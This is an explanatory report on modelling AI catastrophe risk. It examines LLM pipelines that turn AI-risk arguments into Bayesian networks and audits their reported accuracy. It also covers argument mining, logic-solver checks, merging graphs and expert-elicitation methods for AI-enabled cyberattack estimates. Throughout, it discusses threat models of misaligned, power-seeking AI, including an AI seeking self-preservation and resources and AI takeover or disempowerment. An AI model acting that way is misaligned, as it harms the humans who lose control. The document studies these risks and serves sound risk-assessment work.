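[Harm]: The system causes serious harm after release.
  + [Misaligned]: The system pursues goals its developers did not intend.
[Warning]: The safety tests produce a warning.
  + [Misaligned]
```

Changing an arrow's meaning from support to cause can reverse its direction. In "the lawn is wet, so it rained", the wet lawn supports the claim about rain, but the rain caused the wet lawn. Authors writing about AI risk describe both support and cause, often in the same paragraph, and Meyer's earlier prompts failed partly because the model confused the two.

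Next, a program turns the graph into questions about the overall probability of each state of every node, and the probability of that state under each combination of the parents' states. *AMTAIR*, the thesis chapter on the prototype's design, demonstrates this on a textbook network in which rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass and rain makes people less likely to run the sprinkler. The program generates 18 questions for this network, although seven probabilities are enough to define it. For a larger graph drawn from Carlsmith's argument, it generated more than 100.

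A second request to the language model fills in the answers, in a notation that Meyer calls BayesDown. It is ArgDown with the numbers added:

```
[Harm]: The system causes serious harm after release.
  "priors":     p(harm) = 0.058
  "posteriors": p(harm | misaligned) = 0.25
                p(harm | not misaligned) = 0.01
```

The real notation has more brackets and unusual labels. Its "posteriors" are the entries of the conditional probability table, and the "priors" of a node with parents are its overall probability. That probability is redundant, since anyone can calculate 0.058 from the table and the 20% chance of misalignment. Storing it separately means the stored and calculated values could be inconsistent.

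When an author gives a probability as a percentage, the model copies it. For "very likely", Meyer's method suggests about 0.85, and "at least 30%" becomes a range. Where the text gives no probability, the model supplies a plausible value, or the software assumes maximum ignorance, which for a yes/no node means 50%. BayesDown has no field for recording where a probability came from, so a reader cannot tell an author's considered estimate from a default. The prompt that *AMTAIR* prints for this step tells the model to "estimate" the probabilities and has slots for the questions and the graph, but none for the source text. Unless the document reaches the model by another route, the model has to recall the author's figures or make up its own.

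The software must then check that the graph has no loops. The usual method is to repeatedly remove nodes that have no remaining parents. Any nodes that can't be removed are in a loop or depend on one. *AMTAIR* lists this check as part of the pipeline and says that a malformed graph will be sent back for another extraction, but the parser printed in the chapter does not include the check. The prompt does ask the language model to look for loops, but this is weaker protection because the same model may have created them.

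Finally, the program draws the network in a web browser. Users can drag nodes and click on one to see its table. Colours run from red for low probability to green for high, so a likely catastrophe would appear in green. Each node's label uses the extracted overall probability, or 0.5 if there is none.

In the chapter's rain example, the results table gives the sprinkler an overall probability of 0.448 and the wet grass 0.322. From the conditional probabilities in the same table, the sprinkler should have 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.322 and the wet grass about 0.45, so the two values were almost certainly swapped. The coherence test the chapter reports did not catch this because it checks that each probability and its complement add up to one, which they still do. Recalculating the overall probabilities from the conditional ones would have caught the error.

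### Which accuracy figures came from a test

The thesis reports many performance figures, and the evidence behind them varies. The best-documented figures are based on graphs that two people with experience in formal logic drew by hand from Carlsmith's report and from a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how near-term AI might add to existential risk.

| Figure | What it compares | Texts | Status |
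|---|---|---|---|
| About 85% overlap on main causal links, about 70% on nodes, correlation of about 0.6 between probabilities | The two people with each other | 2 | Measured, but without the software |
| F1 score of 0.75 to 0.80 on structure, about 20% worse on blog posts | AMTAIR with human graphs | Not stated | Presented as measured |
| Probabilities within 0.15 of expert estimates in 70% of cases | AMTAIR with human estimates | Not stated | Presented as measured |
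| 70–80% structural accuracy | Nothing | 0 | Level at which Meyer expects the tool to be useful |
| Under two minutes for a paper that took each person four to six hours | AMTAIR with the two people | 1 | A measurement in one chapter, a projection in an appendix |

The F1 score combines the share of the program's arrows that are right with the share of the human's arrows that the program found. Suppose a person draws 30 arrows and the program draws 28, of which 22 match. The program has drawn six wrong arrows and missed eight, and its F1 score is 0.76, which is within the range Meyer gives. Leaving out an arrow is also a claim, so a graph with a score in this range may need a lot of repair.

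Accounts also conflict on whether the comparison between machine and human took place on any scale. Meyer's validation appendix lists the scores as measured, but *AMTAIR* calls comprehensive validation future work and describes what it "would likely reveal". Without the number of texts or the scoring rules, the F1 figures are best read as a rough impression from development.

The agreement between the two people also deserves some caution. The appendix prints their graphs of the Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen paper, and the descriptions are almost word for word the same. Both graphs contain the same 15 nodes, and the names differ only in that one has "State-Corporation" where the other has "State-Cooperation". Two people working separately are unlikely to write identical sentences, so they probably shared a draft or a template. The lower figure of 70% agreement on nodes may come from their work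 on Carlsmith. On probabilities, where the paper offered only phrases such as "may intensify", they differed by up to 30 percentage points. If careful readers differ that much, agreement with one of them is a poor measure of whether a language model got the number right.

The thesis is more useful on the kinds of mistake to expect. In *Discussion*, the chapter on limitations, Meyer gives the example of a sentence that concedes current methods might achieve alignment but argues that economic pressure makes technical solutions insufficient. A person sees one argument, in which the pressure undermines the solution, but the system may return two separate claims with no arrow between them because the sentence doesn't use a word like "causes". The chapter also has a section headed as results from red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system fail. The section lists attacks worth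 trying, such as contradictory texts and circular arguments, but reports no outcomes.

### A transcription test on Carlsmith

Carlsmith's argument should be the easiest case for extraction, since he numbered his premises and gave a probability for each. The thesis contains two versions of those numbers, one in the main text of *Context and Theoretical Foundations* and one in its footnotes, and neither matches Carlsmith's.

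| Position | Carlsmith's report | Main text of the thesis | Footnotes of the thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | APS systems feasible by 2070: 0.65 | Transformative AI this century: 0.80 | APS systems by 2070: 0.65 |
| 2 | Strong incentives to build them: 0.80 | Systems pursue objectives: 0.95 | Alignment is harder: 0.40 |
| 3 | Alignment much harder: 0.40 | Incentives to seek power: 0.40 | Deployment despite misalignment: 0.70 |
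| 4 | High-impact power-seeking: 0.65 | Enough capability to be a threat: 0.65 | High-impact power-seeking: 0.65 |
| 5 | Permanent disempowerment: 0.40 | Misaligned despite safety efforts: 0.50 | Permanent disempowerment: 0.40 |
| 6 | Existential catastrophe: 0.95 | Catastrophic outcome: 0.65 | Existential catastrophe: 0.95 |
| Product | 0.051 | 0.064 | 0.045 |
| Total stated | about 5% | about 5% | about 5% |

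Meyer attributes the list in the main text to the MTAIR team's model and notes that several versions of Carlsmith's paper exist, with slightly different estimates. These differences could explain a changed number but not the stated total, because the six figures in the list multiply to 6.4%. The list is also in the thesis's background chapter, so the error may be human and unrelated to the software.

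All three columns would pass an automatic range check, since every figure lies between zero and one. Multiplying the figures reveals a problem in the main-text list but not in the footnotes, whose product of 4.5% rounds to 5%. Yet the footnotes omit Carlsmith's premise about incentives and include a premise about deployment, at 0.70, that isn't one of his six. Because a total can be right when its parts are wrong, each part has to be checked against the source. A pipeline could make this easier by storing each number with the sentence it came from. Software can confirm that the sentence appears in the document and contains the number, so a person only needs to judge whether the sentence is about the node.

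AMTAIR's own extraction from Carlsmith has a similar problem. The full graph has 23 nodes and 29 arrows, and *AMTAIR* prints an excerpt that gives the overall probability of existential catastrophe as 0.05. The excerpt also gives the probability of human disempowerment as 0.208, and the probability of catastrophe as 0.95 given disempowerment and zero without it. These figures imply a catastrophe probability of 0.208 × 0.95, or about 0.20, which is four times the stated 0.05.

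The number 0.208 is exactly the product of Carlsmith's first three probabilities, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40, which is the chance that all three premises hold. Disempowerment also requires the next two premises, which brings its probability down to 5.4%. The model seems to have attached the running total to the wrong stage of the argument. Inference software normally ignores the stored overall probability of a node that has parents and calculates it from the tables. If the rest of the network reproduces the 0.208, the software will therefore return 20%, while the display still labels the node 0.05.

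The chapter later illustrates how mandatory safety certification might cut the risk from about 5% to about 1.2%. It uses a 0.7 probability of deploying a misaligned system, which it describes as part of Carlsmith's original model. The 0.7 is the figure from the footnotes, so the estimate of the policy's effect starts from a transcription error.

### Reconstructing arguments in other fields

Computer scientists worked on extracting arguments long before anyone tried it on AI risk. Argument mining finds the claims in a text and the relations between them, while argument reconstruction restates the whole argument, including premises the author left out. These systems are relevant here because their developers have been more willing to publish scores than researchers working on AI risk.

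*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha et al., 2026) describes a pipeline that works backwards from a text's main conclusion. A language model lists the claims in the text and picks out that conclusion. The program then prompts the model to find which of the remaining claims support or attack the conclusion, does the same for each of those claims, and continues until it runs out of claims. The model only has to find the premises of one claim at a time, so it never has to work out the whole structure at once.

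Working backwards also prevents loops. The program offers the model only claims it has not yet visited, so no claim can support one of its own premises. This also rules out arrows between claims at the same level, some of which could be real. In a later pass, the program attaches any leftover claims. If that creates a loop, it merges the claims involved into one, so the graph no longer shows the feedback between them.

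Further steps capture distinctions that matter for risk models. Linked premises support a conclusion only in combination, while convergent premises are separate reasons for it. An expert filling in a probability table would treat these differently, since linked premises give the conclusion little support unless both hold. The system also separates attacks on a premise from attacks on an inference. If the argument is "the lawn is wet, so it rained", someone who says that the lawn is dry denies the premise, while someone who says that the sprinkler was on accepts the premise but weakens the step to the conclusion.

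Another step adds unstated premises. In one test argument, a teacher will have to pass every student, because students who fail would leave and the college does not want to lose their fees. The system adds the claims that the board will therefore act to stop students failing and that the teacher has to follow the board's wishes. Both claims are reasonable and the argument needs them, but in a risk model each would be a new node that needs a probability, and the argument's author has never endorsed it.

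Pirozelli and colleagues tested the system on 42 short arguments from a textbook, averaging 332 characters each. The system identified the correct conclusion 92.5% of the time and scored an F1 of 75.7 out of 100 for finding individual claims. It got 80.6% of the links between claims right, counting only arguments where it and the textbook shared at least two claims. Two annotators rated the graphs for completeness and faithfulness, with averages above 2.9 out of 3.

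On standard test collections the results were much weaker:

| Test collection | Finding the claims | Linking them, from raw text | Linking them, with the correct claims supplied | Linking them, earlier system from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of medical trials | 59.7 | 20.8 | 51.5 | 39.7 |
| Persuasive essays by students | 33.0 | 0.4 | 22.9 | 55.7 |

All of these are F1 scores out of 100. The scores in the first two columns are partly an artefact of strict marking, because a claim counts as found only if its boundaries match the reference exactly, and a boundary error also makes the claim's links count as wrong. For a risk model it hardly matters whether a claim starts one word early. The column with the correct claims supplied is fairer to the new system, although it can't be compared directly with the 2022 system, which had to find the claims itself. Even with the correct claims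 supplied, the new pipeline did badly on the essays. Pirozelli and colleagues suggest the likely reason is that the essays are considerably longer than the medical abstracts, and a report like Carlsmith's is far longer still. Pirozelli and colleagues also saw considerable variation between runs on the same text and recommend generating several graphs and keeping the most coherent.

*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) covers a wider range of reasoning. Its engine, GAAR (generalised automatic argument reconstruction), handles deduction, induction, analogy, inference to the best explanation and 60 informal patterns of argument, and it accepts texts that contain fallacies. The paper reports that GAAR, run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, beat every alternative tested, including simply asking a language model for a reconstruction. It also provides a dataset of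 reconstructions, Arguinas, for studying whether models that learn to reconstruct arguments get better at other critical-thinking tasks. The texts run from a few sentences to a few paragraphs, so the result is encouraging for individual passages of the AI risk literature but does not show how a system would connect a premise on page 4 with a qualification on page 40.

### What a logic solver can check

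An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Validity depends on an argument's form, so a computer can test it, usually with a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that searches for a way to make a set of logical statements all true. The user gives the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If the solver finds a way to make them all true, the premises can hold while the conclusion fails, so the argument is invalid. If no such way exists, the argument is valid.

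Take a stripped-down version of the takeover passage in the previous section:

1. A company deploys agents it does not understand.
2. If a company deploys such agents, some have unintended goals.
3. If some agents have unintended goals and nobody responds, there is a takeover.
4. Therefore there is a takeover.

The four basic claims (deployment, unintended goals, response and takeover) can each be true or false, which gives 16 combinations. The solver finds one that makes the premises true and the conclusion false, in which deployment happens, the agents have unintended goals, somebody responds and there is no takeover. The argument therefore needs the further premise that nobody responds. Once the modeller adds it, none of the 16 combinations is a counterexample.

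*ReviewScore* (2025), a system for spotting misinformed comments in peer reviews of AI papers, reconstructs reviewers' arguments in a loop. A language model restates an argument as premises and a conclusion and translates them into formal logic, and a SAT solver checks whether the conclusion follows. If it doesn't, the model is given that result and tries again. If it does, the model turns the formulas back into ordinary sentences, and a language model judges whether they are faithful to what the reviewer wrote. If they aren't, the model is given the reasons and tries again. After ten rounds the system returns the last version, whether or not it has passed.

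With Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the language model, every reconstruction was valid, and human annotators rated the reconstructions 4.5 out of 5 on average for faithfulness. Validity is easy to achieve here, because a loop that repeats until an argument passes the solver's check will usually produce one that passes. Any argument becomes valid if one adds the premise "if all of the above is true, then so is the conclusion". Contradictory premises also make every conclusion follow, so a careful user also runs the solver on the premises alone to check that they are consistent. The faithfulness score guards against these problems, but it depends on the annotators' judgement.

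Arguments about AI risk are particularly hard to handle with this method because their authors seldom claim that anything follows with certainty. "Some of those agents will have goals their makers never intended" is a prediction, but premise 2 above turns it into a rule. The modeller can keep the rule and express the doubt as a probability that the premise is true. The probability that the conclusion of a valid argument is false is then at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. With four premises at 90% each, the conclusion is at least 60% likely, however the premises depend on one another. Like Carlsmith's total, this is only a lower bound, because the conclusion may also come true in another way.

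### Merging the graphs of many texts

Combining or comparing graphs extracted from several hundred texts requires a program to recognise when two authors are discussing the same thing. The AMTAIR parser treats two nodes as the same if their names match exactly, and it keeps the first description it finds. This works within a single text, where the prompt tells the model to use consistent names. Across texts, it would split one idea into several nodes whenever the wording differs, and it would merge different ideas that share a name, such as "alignment" as a property of one system and "alignment" as a research field.

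Matching by meaning is better, and the standard way is to convert each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, such that similar texts get similar lists. Meyer proposes this for comparing extractions. Embeddings are useful for a first filter but not for the final decision. "Developers will solve alignment by 2040" and "Developers will not solve alignment by 2040" have the same topic and nearly the same words, so their embeddings are likely to be close. There are also many pairs to compare. If 300 texts yield 20 nodes each, there are 6,000 nodes and about 18 million pairs. If the filter leaves 10,000 pairs for a language model to judge, and the model is right 99% of the time, it will still make about 100 wrong decisions. One bad merger in the middle of a graph can connect two unrelated arguments.

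Even authors who know each other's work well make claims that don't match exactly. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table that maps its own claims to Carlsmith's premises and warns that the two sets are closely related but not identical. Carlsmith says that building systems without dangerous goals will be much harder than building attractive systems that have them, while the review says that some capable systems will develop misaligned goals. The first claim is about difficulty and the second is about what will happen. Someone could accept that alignment is very hard and still expect developers to hold back every misaligned system. A program that merged the two nodes and averaged their probabilities would produce an estimate of neither claim. Averaging estimates for different dates causes the same problem, since one person could believe both 30% by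 2040 and 65% by 2070.

Readers also divide arguments at different levels of detail. Meyer gives a short passage saying that advanced AI will probably seek self-preservation and resources and that this could be catastrophic without careful alignment. One reader draws a chain of three nodes, with a single node for the AI's goals. Another draws five, with separate nodes for self-preservation, resources and the failure of alignment. Both readings are fair, but a merged graph that keeps all these nodes represents the same danger twice. A modeller has to choose one level of detail before merging, or show the coarse node as a summary of the finer ones.

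Arrows can conflict even when nodes match. One author argues that competition between laboratories weakens safety work. Another argues that weak safety work by one laboratory pushes the others to compete harder. Neither graph has a loop, but the merged graph does, so the modeller has to check for loops again after every merge. Some of these conflicts go away when the modeller treats each year separately. Others are real disagreements about how the world works, and for those it is usually better to keep both models and give each a weight. If a modeller puts 60% on a structure that implies a 10% risk and 40% on one that implies 2%, the combined risk is 6.8%, and readers can see how much of it depends on the choice of structure. Voting on each arrow separately could produce a graph that none of the authors would recognise. It would also count a missing arrow as disagreement, although the author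 may never have considered that link.

Repetition is the hardest problem to notice. Much of the argument about AI catastrophe comes from a few influential texts that later authors restate. Suppose five texts estimate a risk at 5% and a sixth estimates it at 50%. The average is 12.5%. If the five figures all come from one report, there are only two separate estimates, and their average is 27.5%. The error is larger when repeated arguments are treated as new evidence. Suppose a claim starts at 5% and one good argument doubles the odds in its favour, raising it to about 9.5%. A program that finds the same argument in ten texts and counts it each time will double the odds ten times and reach 98%.

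AMTAIR's first stage already records citations, which help to trace copied arguments. A merging program could group all the texts that trace a claim to the same source and count the group once. Meyer's plans for combining many authors into a "consensus model" include giving more weight to influential, much-cited work. Those weights would need the same correction, because the most cited arguments are also the most copied. Citations won't reveal every copy, since people repeat arguments without naming the source and change them along the way. For example, the list of probabilities in the main text of Meyer's thesis differs from Carlsmith's in its wording and most of its numbers, so a program that looked for duplicates by comparing claims and figures would probably count it as a second, independent estimate of the risk.

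## Eliciting probabilities from a panel of human experts

However a modeller obtains the graph, most of its nodes will lack a usable probability. Writers on AI risk seldom give a probability for each step of an argument, and those who do may have had a different date or definition in mind than the modeller. Modellers usually ask experts instead. But experts who are asked informally might each picture a different event, and each would probably be too sure of the answer. Expert elicitation is a set of precautions against these errors.

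Most protocols follow the same sequence. The modeller chooses a panel, briefs it, words the questions and collects a first round of private estimates. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their numbers, and the modeller combines the results.

### Choosing and briefing the panel

For a model of AI misuse, the ideal panellist understands both AI systems and the field in which someone might misuse them. Few people do, and many of them decline to take part. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) invited twenty people who worked at the intersection of AI and cybersecurity. Eleven accepted, and two of those had to drop out beforehand. For a larger study later that year, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43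 cybersecurity experts and recruited nine. SaferAI, a research organisation, led both studies. Neither panel was a random sample. People who think fears of AI hacking are overblown may be less willing to spend weeks on the question, which would tilt the panel towards those who are worried.

In the first study the team split the panel into two groups, because groups of more than five tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion. They put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups and made sure each group had members from both government and private companies.

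Experts in a field aren't necessarily good at estimating probabilities. Murray and colleagues, in the methodology paper behind the scenario calculation described earlier, recommend giving experts some forecasting training and a few calibration exercises. In a typical exercise, people answer ten factual questions, such as the length of a river, by giving ranges that they are 90% sure contain the answers. When they look up the answers, most people find that far more than the expected one falls outside its range, and they learn to give wider ranges next time.

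The briefing also contains evidence, such as past success rates and incident reports, which creates a risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Murray and colleagues ran a small test of this while building their baseline estimates. They sent an expert reviewer twelve probabilities with supporting reasons, having falsified three of them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is reassuring, but the test involved only one person and a subject with many case histories. A reviewer of loss-of-control estimates would have much less evidence to check a false number against.

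### Asking about the hardest task a system can solve

The question should pass the clarity test described earlier, so that two experts would agree on whether the event had happened. For AI misuse, the modeller also has to specify how capable the AI system is. Otherwise, an expert asked how much "AI" will help attackers may be thinking of last year's chatbot or of a system that doesn't exist yet.

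SaferAI's researchers specify the system by the tasks it can do. They order the tasks in a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) from easy to hard. They then pick one task and ask an expert to estimate the probability of the step in question, assuming that task is the hardest the system can solve. The expert repeats the estimate for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. The estimates give points on a curve from benchmark performance to probability, and the modeller can interpolate between them.

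In the first study, the step was a criminal group creating and deploying malicious software after tricking its way into a large company's network. The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 competition-style hacking puzzles. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, which gives a rough measure of difficulty. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%, so the experts had to estimate how much each hypothetical system would raise it.

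Because the question is about a hypothetical system, the answer stays useful when companies release new models. When government testers tried several leading models on Cybench in 2024, the models reliably solved most tasks that had taken people up to 32 minutes, but few harder ones. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was solving more than half of the benchmark. A modeller with the curve could read off a new probability without reconvening the panel.

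The question is hard to answer because experts have to infer a system's general ability from one puzzle, and then infer real-world success from that ability. Some of the panellists pointed out that a puzzle can take people a long time because it is tedious or depends on an obscure piece of knowledge, neither of which is much evidence of skill. They also wanted to know how well defended the target was, how much time the criminals had, and how good the criminals were at using language models. Experts will make different assumptions about these details if the question doesn't specify them.

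The team did settle one such condition in advance by having the experts assume that attackers had already got past the safeguards companies build to stop criminals from using their models. The modeller must therefore account for the chance of access afterwards. If attackers succeed 60% of the time with the system and 25% without it, and have a 50% chance of getting access, their overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 42.5%. Quoting 60% as the risk from releasing the system would ignore the safeguards.

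For other dangers, the method needs a test whose tasks have an agreed order of difficulty. Such a test is easier to create for hacking than for, say, an AI system's willingness to deceive its developers.

### Estimating, discussing and revising

The Delphi method is the oldest of the standard procedures. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed it in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes its usual form. Each expert receives the briefing and writes down an estimate and a rationale, without seeing anyone else's. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary of the numbers, the main arguments on each side and the reasoning behind any outliers. The experts then revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the estimates stop changing much.

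Anonymity prevents the panel from simply deferring to its most senior member, but it doesn't remove the pressure to move toward the group's average. An expert who sees that everyone else said 20% may move from 60% to 30% because of a good argument, or because disagreeing with the group is uncomfortable. The reason can't be determined from the numbers alone, so it is useful to collect rationales in both rounds.

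The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi method. Experts investigate the question, make a private estimate, discuss the results, and then make a second private estimate. The facilitator aggregates the second estimates mathematically. The experts don't have to reach agreement, because the discussion is for sharing evidence and finding out whether they have read the question in the same way.

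For each quantity, the expert gives four answers:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, as a percentage, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Experts give the extremes first because people who start with a best guess tend to build a narrow range around it. Starting with the extremes makes experts think of reasons why the value could be very low or very high. The fourth answer lets them choose ranges that feel natural to them rather than having to give, say, an exact 90% range.

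The facilitator can then rescale the experts' ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert's lowest value is 30%, the highest is 60%, the best guess is 40% and the confidence is 60%. To turn this into a 90% range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower end moves from 30% to 25% and the upper end from 60% to 70%. This assumes, for convenience, that the range widens in proportion to the confidence. More elaborate methods fit a probability distribution to the four answers.

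The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) gives the experts' meeting a larger role. Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley of the University of Sheffield developed it as a set of templates for a facilitated workshop. The experts first write down private judgements, often a median and two quartiles. The quantity is equally likely to be above or below the median, and the quartiles divide each half into two equally likely parts. In a variant called the roulette method, each expert distributes a fixed number of chips among boxes that represent ranges of values. The facilitator draws everyone's distribution on one chart, and the experts explain their differences.

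In the last step of a SHELF workshop, the group agrees on one distribution. The facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so the experts can agree on an answer without sharing one opinion. Someone who still thinks the probability is 10% can accept that such an observer, having heard a colleague argue well for 30%, would give the higher figure some weight. The result depends more on the facilitator's skill than under IDEA, and a confident talker has more room to influence it. An advantage over averaging the experts' estimates is that the group can notice when two opinions rest on the same faulty report.

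### Testing the experts with questions that have answers

Delphi and IDEA usually give each expert's answers equal weight. In 1991, the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed that modellers measure how good each expert is and weight the answers accordingly. His classical model adds seed questions from the expert's own field. The analyst knows the answers to these, or will soon, but the expert does not.

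For each seed question the expert states a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Call these expected shares p. After N seed questions, the analyst counts the shares s that actually fell in each bin and measures how far s is from p:

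I(s, p) = Σᵢ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

calibration score = 1 − F(2N × I(s, p))

Here F is the cumulative distribution function of a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It is close to 1 for a good record and close to 0 for a poor one.

An expert could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score, which rewards narrow ones. For one question it is

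information = ln(U − L) + Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁))

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the expert's three percentiles, x₀ is L and x₄ is U. L and U are the limits of a range wide enough to hold every expert's answers, with a small margin at each end. The score is zero when an expert spreads belief evenly over the whole range, and it rises as the percentiles close in. The analyst averages it over the questions. Each expert's weight is then

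weight = calibration × information, or 0 if calibration is below a cut-off

and the analyst scales the weights so that they add up to one. The cut-off can be a conventional value such as 0.05, or whichever value makes the combined panel score best on the seed questions.

Suppose three experts answer 20 seed questions, and the cut-off is 0.05. A perfect record would have 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in the four bins.

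| Expert | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 0.8 | 82% |
| Ben | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 18% |
| Dora | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.4 | 0% |

Dora gave the narrowest ranges, but half of the true answers fell outside them, so she gets no weight. Ben's ranges missed six of twenty answers, a common degree of overconfidence, and he keeps some weight. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, while information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of a few, so the weights usually depend mainly on calibration.

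Lorenz and Fritz describe a large example from sea-level research, a 2019 study by Jonathan Bamber and colleagues in which 22 ice specialists used Cooke's procedure to estimate how much the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica will add to the oceans. For each of 24 combinations of ice sheet, year and warming scenario, the specialists gave three percentiles for each of three physical processes, which comes to 216 numbers per person. For 2050 under high warming, weighting the specialists by performance gave an estimate close to the one with equal weights, so performance weighting doesn't always change the answer much.

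Good seed questions are hard to find for AI risk. Experts on sea level can be tested on past ice loss, but there has been no AI takeover to test AI experts on. Questions about AI that resolve within months, such as the best score on a certain benchmark by December, could be a substitute. The answers would show which experts are overconfident. It is unclear whether they would also show who is right about the behaviour of AI systems much more capable than today's, since predicting that behaviour requires different knowledge.

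### Turning several answers into one

Suppose three experts put the probability of an event at 1%, 10% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is 20.3%. The median is 10%. A third method works on odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The modeller multiplies the experts' odds, takes the nth root for n experts, and turns the result back into a probability:

oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)

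o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

p = o / (1 + o)

The three experts' probabilities of 1%, 10% and 50% correspond to odds of 1/99, 1/9 and 1. The geometric mean of the odds is about 0.104, which gives a pooled probability of about 9.4%. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is about 20%, so whether the estimate exceeds a policy limit of 15% would depend on the modeller's choice of average.

The arithmetic mean is the right choice for someone who believes that one of the three experts has the correct picture but has no idea which. It gives each picture a weight of one-third, much as the previous section weighted causal structures. It also suits cases where the disagreement is about how the world works, and where missing a high risk would be much worse than overreacting. Cooke's model uses a weighted version. The weakness of the arithmetic mean is that the highest estimate dominates. If the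 expert at 1% lowered their estimate to 0.01%, the mean would fall only from 20.3% to 20.0%, although that expert would now consider the event a hundred times less likely.

The geometric mean of odds treats new evidence consistently. Suppose the panel learns something that doubles everyone's odds. The geometric mean gives 17.2% whether the modeller pools the experts' estimates before or after this update, while the arithmetic mean gives 28.9% in one order and 33.8% in the other. This consistency makes the geometric mean attractive when the experts share a general picture and differ because each has seen part of the evidence. Forecasters sometimes also move the pooled odds further from even, reasoning that someone with all the evidence would be more certain than any of the experts.

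This method is too sensitive to very low estimates. If the expert at 1% moves to 0.01%, the pooled estimate falls from 9.4% to 2.2%, and if any expert answers zero, the pooled estimate is zero whatever the others think. Experts' estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe do differ by factors of a hundred, so a single pooled number of either kind is hard to interpret without the individual estimates beside it.

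Pooling experts' best guesses also discards each expert's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that this uncertainty accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts from a large standing panel on the future of AI. Disagreement between experts accounted for the other half.

### Two groups, one question

In the two-hour online workshop in early 2025, two groups of experts followed the same protocol but reached different estimates. For each of five Cybench tasks, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and enter an estimate, five minutes to discuss within their group, and two and a half minutes to revise. The table gives each group's average final estimate of the criminals' chance of success, calculated from the individual answers that the team published.

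| Hardest task the system can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28.3% | 27.0% | 1.3 |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 41.5% | 27.7% | 13.8 |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39.0% | 30.0% | 9.0 |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58.3% | 33.0% | 25.3 |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 71.7% | 38.0% | 33.7 |

The average gap is 16.6 percentage points, and it mostly grows as the tasks get harder. Members of Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a system that could solve the harder puzzles would help them a great deal. Members of Group B argued that solving an isolated puzzle is different from making malware work in a messy real network, and that using a language model well is a rare skill.

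The discussion seems to have corrected a misreading, and it also led each group to settle on its own way of reading the evidence. On the easiest task, one member of Group B first entered 75%, then 30% after the discussion. The expert gave no reason, but such a large change looks like the correction of a misreading, which is one purpose of the discussion. On the fourth task, a member of Group A moved from 40% to 55%, towards two colleagues at 55% and 60%. This was the main reason the gap between the groups widened from 18 points to 25. By the last task, a member of Group B wrote that the discussion had taught them to ask whether a puzzle resembled a real network instead of whether it was hard.

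That makes close agreement inside a group weak evidence that the group is right. The two members of Group B who answered to the end gave the same final estimate as each other for each of the two hardest tasks, but with other colleagues they might have agreed on a higher one. It also makes the combined average misleading. For the hardest task, the mean of all five remaining experts is 58%, and none of their estimates was within ten points of that. A decision-maker would learn more from two estimates, each with its reasoning.

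The team dropped two participants who had misunderstood the question, and others left halfway, so the last three rows come from only three people in one group and two in the other. Some participants said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had nudged them to raise their estimate each time. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the participants' written reasons suggest a real disagreement about what hacking puzzles measure, which harder puzzles wouldn't settle. Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to the real task, such as comparing how well people do with and without an AI system.

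### Nine experts and a whole attack

The study published in December 2025 covered a complete risk model, in which a criminal group breaks into a small company through a flaw in its public software, encrypts its data and threatens to publish it. The model had ten quantities to estimate, each with five benchmark tasks, so each of the nine experts gave 50 sets of estimates in the first round. Every set included the four IDEA answers and a rationale. The team used Cybench for some quantities and BountyBench, a collection of 40 real software vulnerabilities, for others. To save effort, they skipped steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI, because AI could improve these only a little.

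Unlike the earlier panel, these experts made both rounds of estimates in their own time, over a period of weeks. Between rounds they met online with facilitators who questioned them about their reasons. The facilitators were superforecasters, people whose past forecasts on questions such as elections and wars have been unusually accurate. For each step of the attack, the experts had to assume that the previous step had succeeded.

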